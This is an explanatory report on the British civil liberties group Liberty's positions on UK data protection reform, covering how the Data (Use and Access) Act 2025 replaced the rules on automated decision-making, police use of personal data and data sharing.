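# Liberty's positions on UK data protection reform and automated decision-making

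## Who is Liberty, and what did the reforms change?

Liberty is a British civil liberties organisation. Between 2021 and 2025, it opposed successive UK governments' plans to loosen data protection law, which sets out how organisations may collect and use information about people. Its objections concern automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. They also concern police use of personal data and the independence of the data regulator. The plans first went before Parliament as the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), which never became law. Much of that bill returned in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUA Act).

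Liberty is a membership organisation independent of government. In its submission on the government's white paper on artificial intelligence (AI), Liberty (2023) describes its people as campaigners, lawyers and policy experts. They answer government consultations, give evidence to parliamentary committees and carry out funded research. They also litigate, including regular cases under the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. An internal Policy Council considers the principles behind Liberty's positions.

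### The old Article 22

The UK GDPR is the UK's general data protection law, kept from EU law after Brexit and since amended. Its Article 22 gave people the right not to be subject to certain decisions, as HSF Kramer's *Legal developments show data privacy trust critical for tech companies* (2021) sets out. The right covered decisions that were based solely on automated processing, including profiling (the use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their health or performance at work), and that had a legal effect on the person or affected them in a similarly significant way.

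In a letter to ministers, Open Rights Group (2024), a digital rights organisation, and other groups gave two examples of automated decisions: the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020, and Uber's decisions to hire and fire drivers, which workers successfully challenged in the Netherlands under rights equivalent to Article 22. But Article 22 did not apply if an official or manager formally took the decision after software had advised them or produced a score, because the decision was then only partly automated. The article's reach therefore depended heavily on what counted as human involvement.

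There were three exceptions, which Harman (2023) lists in a letter to the government. Harriet Harman was then chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. An organisation could take a solely automated decision if:

- the decision was necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- the law required or authorised it; or
- the person had given explicit consent.

The safeguards depended on which exception the organisation relied on. If it relied on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitled the person to human intervention, to put their point of view and to contest the decision. If it relied on legal authority, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to use the data) to notify the person. The person then had a month to request either reconsideration or a new decision not based solely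 on automated processing, and the controller had a further month to respond. Parallel Parliament's *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill Debate* (2021) reproduces a Lords debate in which Baroness Hamwee singled out the option of a new decision as the important one.

Liberty's 2023 submission describes these safeguards correctly but gives the wrong test for when they applied. It quotes the "adverse legal effect" test from section 49 of the 2018 Act, a section that applied to the police. The general rule in Article 22 did not require the legal effect to be adverse.

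It is less clear how much the right achieved in practice. The law firm HSF Kramer judged in 2021 that Article 22 had not had the impact its drafters may have hoped for, perhaps because claimants were reluctant to pay to establish what it meant. That is a practitioner's impression, not a count of cases. Still, the article required an organisation to fit its decision into one of the exceptions before automating it. *UK data reforms unpacked*, by the law firm Freshfields, accordingly treats the old rule as largely a prohibition.

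### From consultation to Act

The government opened its consultation "Data: a new direction" on 10 September 2021 and closed it on 19 November. In question 1.5.17, it asked for views on removing Article 22 altogether, which a government taskforce on innovation and regulatory reform had recommended. Statewatch answered that question in its submission. Liberty responded to the consultation in November, and Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity, later cited Liberty's response in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

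The consultation drew 2,924 responses, 684 of them by email and the rest through an online survey. The UK government's response to *Data: a new direction* (2022) reports support for many of the proposals but lists the loss of human review of automated decisions among respondents' concerns. Ministers published that response on 17 June 2022, according to Adam and Kazim, who criticised the original proposals in the *Law Gazette*. The legislation that followed rewrote Article 22 instead of deleting it.

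The government introduced the first DPDI Bill in 2022 and replaced it in 2023 with the DPDI (No. 2) Bill. On 20 July 2023 Harman wrote to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State responsible for data policy, on behalf of the human rights committee. Harman wrote that clause 12 would effectively reverse the presumption against automated decisions, except for special category data. The law gives this data extra protection, and it includes data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation, and biometric data that identifies a person. The committee asked for safeguards that could expose errors and discrimination, and for independent scrutiny of public authorities' significant systems before they came into use. It did not ask the government to drop the clause.

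The bill reached the House of Lords at the end of that year. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill Debate* (2023) records the debate of 19 December, in which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones remarked that every speaker had expressed concerns. Peers were still examining the bill in Grand Committee in spring 2024. Rights & Security International's *Open letter to DSIT* (2025) notes that the bill then fell because of the general election, and objects to the revival of some of its police clauses.

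Labour won the election, and on 23 October 2024 the new government published the DUA Bill. Big Brother Watch (2025), a privacy campaign group, told MPs that many of the bill's provisions, including those on ADM, were broadly unchanged from its Conservative predecessor. The group also pointed out that Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who led the bill through the Lords, had seen "no strong reason" for one of the revived powers when in opposition. That power allows ministers to add to a list of "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which organisations may use personal data without weighing their own interests against those of the person concerned.

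The bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. Besides the provisions on ADM, it turns the Information Commissioner (ICO), the data protection regulator, into a board-led Information Commission.

### What replaced Article 22

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. It also sets separate rules for law enforcement processing, which is the handling of personal data by police and similar bodies for criminal justice purposes.

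Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is a "significant decision" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect for the person, which is in substance the old threshold. The article does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision. An employee's approval of a computer's score without looking further might therefore not count, though the wording does not settle this.

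Article 22B carries over a restriction for special category data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, an organisation may not automate it fully unless it meets one of two conditions:

- The person has given explicit consent to the use of all the personal data on which the decision rests.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and in either case the use of the data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

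A contract alone is therefore not enough. Article 22B also bans organisations, without exception, from taking a solely automated significant decision if they rely, even in part, on a recognised legitimate interest as their legal ground for using the data. This ban covers ordinary data too.

For everything else, the old presumption has gone. For example, an employer's software might reject job applicants without anyone reading their forms. Under Article 22, the employer had to show that this was necessary for a contract, that the law authorised it or that the applicants had explicitly consented. It now needs only safeguards and one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, other than a recognised legitimate interest. If the software also uses information about applicants' health, the stricter conditions of Article 22B apply.

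Those safeguards are in Article 22C, and they cover every solely automated significant decision that uses personal data, whichever legal ground the organisation relies on. The controller must have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- enable them to make representations about it;
- enable them to obtain human intervention; and
- enable them to contest it.

This scheme is more uniform than the old one, where the protection depended on which exception applied. It is also less specific about timing, since Article 22C itself has no equivalent of the one-month periods in section 14.

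If the 2020 A-level grades were solely automated decisions, the reforms as enacted would require the exam authorities to let pupils contest them. Pupils would, however, lose their right under the earlier law not to have software alone decide their grades unless an exception applied. Open Rights Group and its co-signatories had argued in December 2024 that pupils could have challenged the grades under the earlier law but could not do so under the proposed changes, which is a stronger claim than the enacted text supports.

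Article 22D lets the Secretary of State alter the scheme by regulations. Harman's committee had asked the government to consider allowing ministers only to increase the safeguards, and Article 22D comes close to that for the safeguards themselves. Ministers may require additional measures, set more detailed requirements (including how and when controllers must act) or rule that a particular measure is inadequate, but they may not amend Article 22C.

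The powers over the definitions, however, let a minister specify that a type of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement, and that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect. If regulations treated a brief human check as meaningful, every decision with such a check would fall outside Articles 22B and 22C, even though the wording of the safeguards had not changed. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. Big Brother Watch considers this a weak control, because MPs last refused to approve regulations under that procedure in 1978.

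Section 80 came into force on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* regulations (2026), which the minister Ian Murray signed on 29 January 2026. This was slightly later than the UK government had planned in *Data Use and Access Act 2025: plans for commencement*, which scheduled the main data protection changes for about six months after Royal Assent. The change is not retrospective, so any old safeguards that applied to a decision taken before 5 February still apply to it.

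### Liberty's papers

Liberty has set out its position on these issues in several kinds of document over several years. As of May 2026, its web page *Data protection briefings and reports* (2021) listed nothing later than March 2025 and no briefing devoted to the DPDI Bill or the DUA Bill. But the list omits the June 2023 submission on AI, which criticises the DPDI Bill by name, so the lack of an entry is only weak evidence that Liberty wrote no such briefing.

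Other papers predate the DUA Bill, including Liberty's evidence to the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, its response to the Commons Science and Technology Committee (2022), and its *Automated Decision Making* (2022). *Automated Decision Making* sets out principles in the form of questions for Liberty's staff to ask about any ADM system, such as whether it is lawful and how it affects marginalised groups. It expressly leaves later policy positions open. Liberty also says it is one of the groups behind Public Law Project's *Key principles for an alternative AI white paper* (2023).

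| Date | Paper or position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Undated, after March 2021 | Liberty: evidence on new technologies in the justice system | Own paper |
| November 2021 | Response to "Data: a new direction" | Own paper |
| Undated, 2021–22 | Two Lords briefings on the serious violence duty in the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill | Joint briefings |
| March 2022 | Liberty: principles on ADM | Own principles, accepted by its Policy Council |
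| November 2022 | Liberty: response on the governance of AI | Own paper |
| June 2023 | Public Law Project: principles for an alternative AI white paper | Joint paper |
| June 2023 | Liberty: submission on the AI white paper | Own paper |
| By February 2025 | Opposition to clause 80 of the DUA Bill, according to Big Brother Watch | Reported support |
| March 2025 | Briefing on the single unique identifier for children in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill | Own paper |
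| 2 April 2025 | Letter to ministers on police use of ADM | Joint letter |

Evidence of Liberty's position is thinnest on the DUA Bill's general rules. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, signed the April 2025 letter, *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), but it deals only with the police provisions. Big Brother Watch's *Rights groups and academics warn Home Secretary of law enforcement risks* (2025) presents the letter as Big Brother Watch's own initiative, with more than 30 others joining. The December 2024 letter organised by Open Rights Group did address Article 22, but Liberty did not sign it. The remaining evidence is Big Brother Watch's report that Liberty was one of nine organisations supporting a Lords amendment against clause 80, which became section 80. Liberty's own detailed criticism of changes to Article 22 dates from 2023 and concerns the DPDI Bill.

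## Why does Liberty oppose looser rules on automated decisions?

Liberty was trying to restrict solely automated decisions more than four years before the DPDI Bill appeared. In November 2017, when the House of Lords was examining the bill that became the Data Protection Act 2018, the Green peer Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb proposed Amendment 75, which would have barred such decisions wherever they engaged a person's rights under the Human Rights Act 1998. That Act allows people to enforce the European Convention on Human Rights in UK courts. In her speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL] Debate*, she thanked Liberty for its work on the bill and argued that a person must judge whether the computer's result is reasonable.

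In the exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), the minister, Lord Ashton of Hyde, replied that the amendment would not work. He argued that every decision about personal data, even an entirely lawful one, at least engages the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the Convention. The amendment would therefore have cancelled out the bill's own provisions for ADM. When Baroness Hamwee asked whether automated decisions might infringe the rights they engaged, Ashton accepted that they could, but expected the bill's safeguards to prevent it.

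A decision engages a right when it affects something the right protects, and violates the right only if the interference is unjustified. Because engagement alone would have triggered the ban, Ashton's objection has force for decisions by the state, but less for those by private companies. In a human rights memorandum on the DUA Bill, quoted by Big Brother Watch, a later government said that automated decisions by private organisations would generally not engage Article 8, because those organisations are not part of the state. On that view, the amendment would not have banned most automated decisions by companies.

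Baroness Jones tried again in December 2017 with amendments that Liberty had drafted. In her speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017), she accused ministers of confusing processing with deciding. The amendments would still have let a computer gather data, analyse it and even recommend a decision, provided that a human made the final decision. This addressed ministers' fear that the intelligence services would have to stop acting on automated processing. It did not address Ashton's complaint that the ban was too broad, since the ban would still have covered any final decision that engaged a right.

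Brendan O'Hara of the Scottish National Party took up the same idea in the Commons, and Privacy International (2018) proposed a similar change. O'Hara's Amendment 5 would have required a human decision-maker at the end of the process wherever an automated decision could affect human rights (Parallel Parliament, *3rd reading*, 2018). MPs rejected it by 310 votes to 282 on 9 May 2018 (UK Parliament, *Data Protection Bill*, 2018).

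### The 2022 principles

Liberty's next attempt at a general position handles the problem of breadth better. In March 2022 two members of staff asked Liberty's Policy Council to endorse a set of questions about any ADM system. Staff would first ask whether a policy engages or interferes with human rights, then whether it is lawful, and then whether it is necessary and proportionate. Engaging human rights would therefore not by itself settle the inquiry. The remaining questions form what Liberty calls an anti-oppression analysis, which covers the wider systems of oppression around the technology and its effect on marginalised groups.

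Staff applied these questions to the 2020 A-level algorithm, and the council accepted them as a good framework. Liberty did not intend staff to apply them as a formula, so they are useful for an organisation deciding which cases to take up, but they do not establish what Parliament should ban. When Liberty argued in 2023 that some AI should be banned entirely, it listed any system that "engages" Human Rights Act freedoms among its areas of high concern, which brought back the difficulty Ashton had raised.

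### What Liberty argued in 2023

Liberty's June 2023 submission on the AI white paper criticises both the existing law and the DPDI Bill. Liberty objected that the law allowed significant solely automated decisions under wide-ranging conditions, and that its safeguards on automated decisions did not cover partly automated ones. It still considered Article 22 a stronger minimum protection than the bill's replacement. Quoting Connected by Data, a group that campaigns on how society governs data, Liberty said the bill would "flip the original regulation in Article 22 on its head" by making automation lawful except in circumstances judged risky, whereas previously it had been unlawful except when safe.

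The phrase correctly describes the direction of the change for ordinary personal data, but it makes the old rule sound better than it was. None of the three exceptions in Article 22 depended on whether a system was safe, so a badly designed one could satisfy any of them. The phrase also omits that the bill kept a restriction on special category data.

Liberty's other main argument is that human review of a computer's output can become a "rubber stamp" because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to that output. Staff may know little about how a system works, partly because manufacturers restrict information about it. They may also lack the time to examine its results or the authority to overrule them. Liberty quoted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, on how people who receive advice from machines often become less critical of it over time. Liberty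 concluded that partly automated decisions carry similar risks to solely automated ones, and that the law should stop distinguishing between them.

The submission does not measure how often officials defer to software, so it shows a plausible risk rather than a known rate of error. Lord Lucas, a Conservative peer, had described one way people could defer to software during the November 2017 debate. In his example, a large company uses software to score a couple of thousand job applications, and a manager sets the cut-off based on how many people there is time to interview. The manager has then decided who gets an interview without understanding the scores.

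### Does distrust of human review undermine Article 22?

If human reviewers often approve whatever the computer produces, a right to human review protects people less than it seems to. This argument also counts against Liberty's own 2017 amendments, which would have allowed a computer to recommend a decision as long as a human formally made it. By Liberty's 2023 reasoning, the computer's recommendation could still have determined the outcome.

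Human reviewers might make people more comfortable with an automated system without making it better. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025), prepared for MPs examining the DUA Bill, cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which participants were 7% more likely to support the use of ADM when a human was involved, but the human generally made the decisions less accurate. This is awkward for Liberty, which recommends a right to request human intervention as one of its accountability measures, and for the government, whose new scheme relies on the same right.

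But Article 22 did not depend entirely on the quality of the reviewer, because it required an organisation to qualify for an exception before automating a decision at all. Reviewing a complaint also differs from approving a queue of computer results, because the person affected can supply facts that the software never had. Liberty's other proposals, such as a right to an explanation and a mandatory risk assessment modelled on Canada's, do not rely on a reviewer either. Distrust of human review is therefore a better argument for extending protection to partly automated decisions than for abandoning Article 22.

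Liberty is less clear about what it would extend. If the old prohibition covered partly automated decisions, it would apply to a great many ordinary ones. For example, a lender whose staff consulted a credit score would have to fit each significant decision into one of the exceptions. It would be less disruptive to leave these decisions lawful but give people notice, reasons and a way to object. Lord Clement-Jones took roughly this approach in his amendments to the DPDI Bill. According to a list of amendments published by UK Parliament, they would have required safeguards from public authorities whenever a significant decision "meaningfully" involved automated processing. The bill fell before becoming law.

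According to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), when MPs asked for protection to cover partly automated decisions, the government replied that these already have meaningful human involvement. In saying so, the government assumed the point in dispute, which is whether the official's involvement is meaningful in practice.

Article 22A's test of "no meaningful human involvement" partly addresses Liberty's concern about rubber-stamping. Lord Clement-Jones sought similar wording in 2017, but Ashton refused it, saying that "solely" already had this meaning. Big Brother Watch, which opposed the rest of the clause, welcomed the clarification. However, the test may not help where an official looks at the case properly and still defers to the score.

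### A refused benefit claim

Suppose a government department uses software to assess benefit claims. The software refuses a claim based on the claimant's postcode and job history, and no official looks at the claim. The refusal has a legal effect, so it is a significant decision under both the old and new rules.

A claimant has no contract with the department, and their consent is hard to regard as free when they need the money. Under the old Article 22, the department would therefore have looked for legislation authorising the automated decision. The table is based on the assumption that such legislation existed.

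| Stage | Old Article 22 and section 14 | Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software decides | The department had to show that the law required or authorised an automated decision | The department needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data, other than a recognised legitimate interest, and must have safeguards in place |
| After the refusal | The department had to notify the claimant that software alone had decided | The department must give the claimant information about the decision |
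| If the claimant objects | The claimant had a month to request reconsideration or a new decision not based solely on automated processing | The claimant can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision |
| Deadline for a reply | One month | None in Article 22C itself, though ministers may set one by regulations |

The law reform organisation JUSTICE objected to the equivalent clause of the DPDI Bill because it put the onus on the individual to complain. JUSTICE's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* argues that the clause allows harm to occur first. The objection is partly right in this example. The claimant already had to ask for a new decision under section 14, but the department no longer has to point to a law that lets software decide alone. This change makes little difference to a department that has such a law, but it gives much more freedom to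 private employers, who rarely had one to rely on.

Postcodes and job histories are not special category data, so the stricter conditions of Article 22B do not protect this claimant. But these details can act as proxies for characteristics such as race or sex, as the government recognised in its equality assessment of the DPDI Bill. Big Brother Watch quotes the assessment's account of the A-level algorithm, which gave results that differed by race and sex because of who attended which schools, despite precautions against bias.

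Liberty adds that people who depend on public services leave more records with the state for such systems to use. It cites an American tool for flagging children in need of protection, which drew on data from public drug treatment services but not from private clinics. Similarly, a benefit claimant has a history of state support that the department can score, while someone who has never needed that support does not.

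Ministers have answered this concern by pointing to the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination whether a person or a computer is responsible. Lord Clement-Jones replied in the Lords in December 2017 that the Act gives people no right to the information they would need to investigate suspected machine bias (Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [HL]* (2017)). The claimant in this example would first have to learn that the postcode mattered. Article 22C requires information about the decision but does not specify that it must identify the data that counted against the claimant.

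The Ada Lovelace Institute asked MPs to add a "personalised explanation" that would either explain the individual decision or tell the person what change in their data might have produced a better result. It also asked for a one-month limit on replies. The institute acknowledged that the existing law offered only general information about a system's logic, so the lack of an individual explanation predates the reform, which failed to fix it.

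### The case for the new rules

The best argument for the reform is that a general prohibition obstructs automation that harms nobody. In 2017 Lord Ashton imagined the NHS using software to decide who was eligible for a vaccine. If eligibility depends on a few clear facts, an official who checks every case may add delay and mistakes. On this view, the software should decide, and people should get a human review when they want one. Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* reports that Viscount Camrose, who presented the DPDI Bill to the Lords, described this as "responsible automated decision-making". Camrose put the economic benefit of the whole bill at £10.6 billion over ten years, but that figure does not show how much would come from the clause on automated decisions.

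Article 22C strengthens the government's case, because an organisation can no longer change which safeguards apply by relying on a different exception. The claim that the reform brings legal clarity is less convincing, because a business that reads Article 22A still cannot tell how much checking counts as meaningful, and a minister may later change the answer. Ministers said their powers under Article 22D would let them clarify when the safeguards apply as technology changes, but Big Brother Watch argues that interpreting the law in this way is the job of independent courts.

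Liberty quotes the government's statement in the white paper that industry wanted flexibility and fewer regulatory burdens, though this concerned AI in general. Liberty does not deny that AI can help the economy or public services, and mentions its potential to combat climate change. It objects that the government proposed to judge regulation by its effect on innovation but not on human rights. In its 2022 response to the Commons Science and Technology Committee, Liberty had already criticised ministers for treating human rights as relevant to international rules on AI but not to UK ones.

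The effect of removing Article 22 depends on how much it constrained anyone. If HSF Kramer was right in 2021 that it had achieved little, the public loses less protection than Liberty fears, but businesses are also freed from fewer constraints than ministers suggest.

The government expected the change to bring more automated decisions and accepted that this could lead to discrimination, according to the memorandum that Big Brother Watch quotes. Its impact assessment named race, gender and age as characteristics that biased historical data might affect, and offered the continuing limits on special category data as mitigation. Those limits directly cover race but not gender or age, which are not special category data.

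### The Lords amendments to the DUA Bill

Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records peers' attempts to change or remove clause 80 at the DUA Bill's report stage in the Lords in early 2025. Lord Clement-Jones tabled Amendment 33 to delete the clause, along with several less drastic changes. Amendment 28 would have extended the rules to "predominantly" automated decisions, and Amendment 36 would have given the Secretary of State six months to define meaningful human involvement with the ICO or explain why no definition was needed.

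Another of these amendments would have made public bodies publish details of their ADM systems. Baroness Freeman of Steventon also wanted them to publish evidence that the systems work, and she criticised the records departments had released under the government's algorithmic transparency standard. The record for a Department for Business and Trade tool that finds exporters named the method used to score its performance but gave no results. Another, for a trial of object detection in Cambridgeshire, reported an average precision of 43.5% in the supplier's own testing environment. Liberty had complained in 2023 that the standard was optional. By the time of this debate, ministers described it as mandatory for government departments, though under policy rather than statute.

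The clause became section 80, which omits the word "predominantly" and keeps the minister's power over the definitions. Deleting the clause would have preserved the old Article 22. Liberty considered that article too narrow, so its reported support for deletion is best understood as defending the minimum protection it had described in 2023.

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the Labour minister, argued in committee that predominantly automated decisions already involve meaningful human oversight. The government also promised an ICO code of practice on automated decision-making. Lord Clement-Jones was willing to accept a code as long as the Secretary of State did not have the sole right to define meaningful human involvement. Article 22D does not meet that condition. The ICO can advise organisations on how much checking is enough, but the Secretary of State can make regulations that override this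 advice.

### Calls for a wider law in 2026

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since moved closer to Liberty's position. In 2023 it asked only for better safeguards in the DPDI Bill. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, called for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", and said that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

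The committee had heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A prison officer or manager may take the final decision in these cases, so Articles 22A to 22D might not apply. The examples support Liberty's view that protection should not depend on who formally decides. However, the committee proposes new legislation on AI rather than a return to the old Article 22.

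Two days later Liberty published an article urging the government to make human rights central to its AI strategy. Liberty's *The harms are here* argues that alarm about future dangers should not distract ministers from the harm AI is already causing. It returns to the A-level algorithm and describes a couple whose application for a marriage licence fails because one partner is Greek and a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) algorithm has flagged them.

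The reference to the DWP is probably a mistake. Liberty's 2023 submission attributed the marriage-screening tool to the Home Office and cited Public Law Project's legal action over it. The Home Office is also the more likely owner because it is responsible for immigration and the tool looks for sham marriages. The submission also describes the tool as helping to decide which couples the Home Office should investigate, whereas in the article a couple's application is rejected. If officials investigate and then make the decision themselves, a couple would have to show two things to rely on the safeguards in Article 22C: that being selected for investigation was itself a significant decision, and that no official was meaningfully involved in that selection.

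## What does Liberty say about police use and sharing of personal data?

Police forces follow separate data protection rules, in Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018. Until the DUA Act, these included their own version of Article 22. Section 49 barred a force from taking a solely automated decision that had an adverse legal effect on someone, or otherwise significantly affected them, unless the law required or authorised it. Section 50 required the force to notify the person, who could then have a human reconsider the decision.

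Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced both with sections 50A to 50D, which largely follow Articles 22A to 22D. If a police force wanted software to decide, from criminal records and home addresses, whether to charge or caution suspects, section 49 required a law authorising the software to do so. Now the force needs only the safeguards in section 50C, which match the four in Article 22C.

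A stricter rule still applies to "sensitive processing", roughly the police equivalent of using special category data. A force using such data must have the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. The force does not also have to show that using the data is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest, as an organisation relying on legal authority under Article 22B must.

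### The April 2025 letter

Liberty objected to these changes in the joint letter of 2 April 2025 to Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, and Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State responsible for data policy. The signatories included Akiko Hart and the American digital rights group EFF.

The signatories warned that police could automate decisions based on postcodes, socioeconomic status, inferred emotions or regional accents. Because a postcode can act as a proxy for race, software could treat racial groups differently without triggering the stricter rule on sensitive processing.

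One of the letter's examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Police began using in 2016. Liberty (2021) told the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee that HART rates a person's risk of offending over the next two years as low, medium or high. It uses 34 pieces of data, 29 on criminal history and the others including age, gender and postcode. For a time the police also used Mosaic, a marketing dataset from the credit reference company Experian. One Mosaic category, "crowded kaleidoscope", described low-income "multi-cultural" families in cramped homes.

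Liberty's account shows how information about race can enter a police system indirectly, but not how much the postcode changed anyone's score. HART also fits the letter's main argument poorly. The signatories say it informed charging decisions, so an officer presumably still made them. PredPol, another of their examples, allocated police resources to areas and did not make decisions about individuals. Section 49 would probably not have stopped either system.

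In 2023, Liberty recognised that the rules on solely automated decisions may not apply when a police officer formally makes the decision, even if automation bias determined the outcome. In Liberty's example, an officer arrests a suspect because a computer recommends it and the officer is afraid to go against supposedly better intelligence.

Liberty's 2021 evidence includes figures on how officers treat a computer's suggestions. Fussey and Murray, whose research it cites, observed six Metropolitan Police trials of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The system produced 42 eligible matches, and officers did not accept them all. They dismissed 16 as not credible, lost four people in the crowd and stopped 22, but 14 of those 22 were the wrong person. The sample is small, and an identity check corrected these errors.

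### When is a decision "authorised by law"?

The signatories expected police to interpret "authorised by law" broadly, relying on common law powers and statutes older than the technology they use. They said seven forces had already done this to justify live facial recognition. If this interpretation is right, the stricter rule on sensitive data does little to limit the police.

However, section 49 used the same phrase. If general policing powers can authorise automated decisions now, they arguably could before, so the old prohibition was weaker than the letter implies. If the courts interpret the phrase narrowly, the old prohibition was stronger, but so is the part that still covers sensitive data.

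A 2020 Court of Appeal ruling gives some reason to expect the courts to be strict. Ed Bridges, represented by Liberty's solicitors, won his case against South Wales Police when the court found that the force's use of live facial recognition was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Section 50B sets a different test, so the case is only a guide.

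### Can police withhold the safeguards?

According to the letter, the safeguards would be "completely disregarded" if the police considered that a solely automated decision might protect public or national security. This overstates what the Act allows. Under section 50C(3), a force may withhold them only if:

- an exemption is required for one of the listed reasons;
- the force reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable; and
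- a human is meaningfully involved in the reconsideration.

The listed reasons are broad and include preventing or investigating crime, avoiding obstruction of an official inquiry, and protecting other people's rights, public security and national security. But the exemption must be required for the reason given, so it is not enough that automation might be useful. The signatories also left out the duty to reconsider, although Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025) had described it two months earlier.

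The duty to reconsider is still a poor substitute for telling the person about the decision. Someone who does not know about it cannot point out that the police have the wrong address or have confused them with a relative, and the reviewing officer may see only the information the software used. Big Brother Watch also objected that the bill did not say what should happen if the reviewer found a mistake. The duty presumably includes correcting an error, but section 50C sets no deadline and does not expressly require the force to inform the person afterwards.

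The government had given its reasons in its human rights memorandum, *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024). In the passage Big Brother Watch quotes, the government said police rarely used automated decisions because having to notify people could "tip off" those under investigation. Under the exemption, a force would instead review the decision afterwards.

The risk of a tip-off is a good reason to delay notice during a covert investigation. It does not justify exempting police from giving notice once the investigation is over, or dropping the requirement for a law authorising automation in cases with no secrecy to protect.

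Ministers can also affect how much protection the human check gives, because their power to define meaningful human involvement covers reconsiderations under section 50D. In opposition, Labour's Baroness Jones of Whitchurch worried that a related power in the DPDI Bill to "vary" safeguards could mean reducing them. Parallel Parliament (2024) records that she also raised a parliamentary committee's concern about equivalent wording for the police. Section 50D, like Article 22D, partly addresses this objection because it gives ministers no general power to vary the safeguards.

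### Data collected for one purpose and used for another

Liberty was concerned about data sharing before either bill was introduced. People give information to a school, doctor or passport office for one purpose, and the police or immigration authorities may later use it for another. Data protection law addresses this through purpose limitation, the principle that organisations should not reuse data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for.

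In September 2018 Liberty withdrew from a Home Office consultation on the Law Enforcement Data Service, a planned police "super-database" that would combine the Police National Computer and the Police National Database. Couchman (2018) explained in *Why we're no longer taking part in a consultation* that the Home Office had excluded Liberty's main concerns from discussion, including links with facial recognition. The plan had no agreed policy on how long to keep data, and police had admitted that they would transfer records they no longer had a right to hold. Organisations outside policing could obtain data if they made a "business case".

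Couchman also feared a possible connection with immigration records, though the plan did not include one. That kind of sharing had a precedent. ITPro's *Liberty claims government data-sharing deals lead to rights violations* reports Liberty's finding that the Department for Education gave the Home Office access to school records.

#### The Serious Violence Duty

The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill raised the same problem in 2021. Its Serious Violence Duty required councils, health authorities, schools, prisons and other bodies to work together to prevent violence. In JUSTICE's *Joint Briefing for House of Lords Ahead of Report Stage* (2021) and an abridged version, Liberty and other groups opposed the data-sharing clauses.

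The government described part of the scheme as a "permissive gateway", meaning that organisations could share data but did not have to. The groups replied that clause 16 created an obligation. A local policing body, usually an elected police and crime commissioner, could demand information for its functions under the duty, and the Home Secretary could order an organisation to comply. Disclosure would not breach professional confidentiality or any other restriction "however imposed".

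The groups supported some sharing. They backed an amendment that would have let organisations use anonymised information to plan how to tackle violence, and share personal data under existing powers. Those powers already supported joint work on issues such as domestic abuse. Ministers said the new powers were for cases where existing ones were insufficient, but the groups thought this did not explain why new powers were needed.

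By December 2021 the government had tabled amendments to stop health and social care authorities from disclosing personal information under the duty. This substantial concession followed objections from doctors' and nurses' organisations. It did not cover personal information held by schools or youth custody authorities.

The groups also argued that sharing can make violence harder to detect, because victims stop asking for help. They cited research on domestic homicides and suicides during the pandemic, which found that agencies had previously known of 42% of ethnic minority victims and 58% of white victims. They attributed much of this gap to migrants' fear that services would pass their details to immigration enforcement. They also cited research finding that some migrant women feared the police more than their abusers, which makes the explanation plausible. The percentages alone cannot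 show how much of the gap is due to data sharing.

#### An identifier for every child

The argument for sharing is strongest where children are in danger. Clause 4 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill introduces a duty to share information for safeguarding and welfare. It also provides for a single unique identifier, a number services could use to match their records about the same child. The government began a pilot using NHS numbers in Wigan in April 2025 and expects a fuller picture of each child to improve safeguarding decisions, according to its page *better care for children*.

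In Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2025), an MP defended the identifier by citing Alexis Jay's inquiry into child sexual abuse, and said poor data sharing between health services, police and social services was one of the system's biggest problems. On this view, police may miss a child who needs help if they never see a doctor's concerns.

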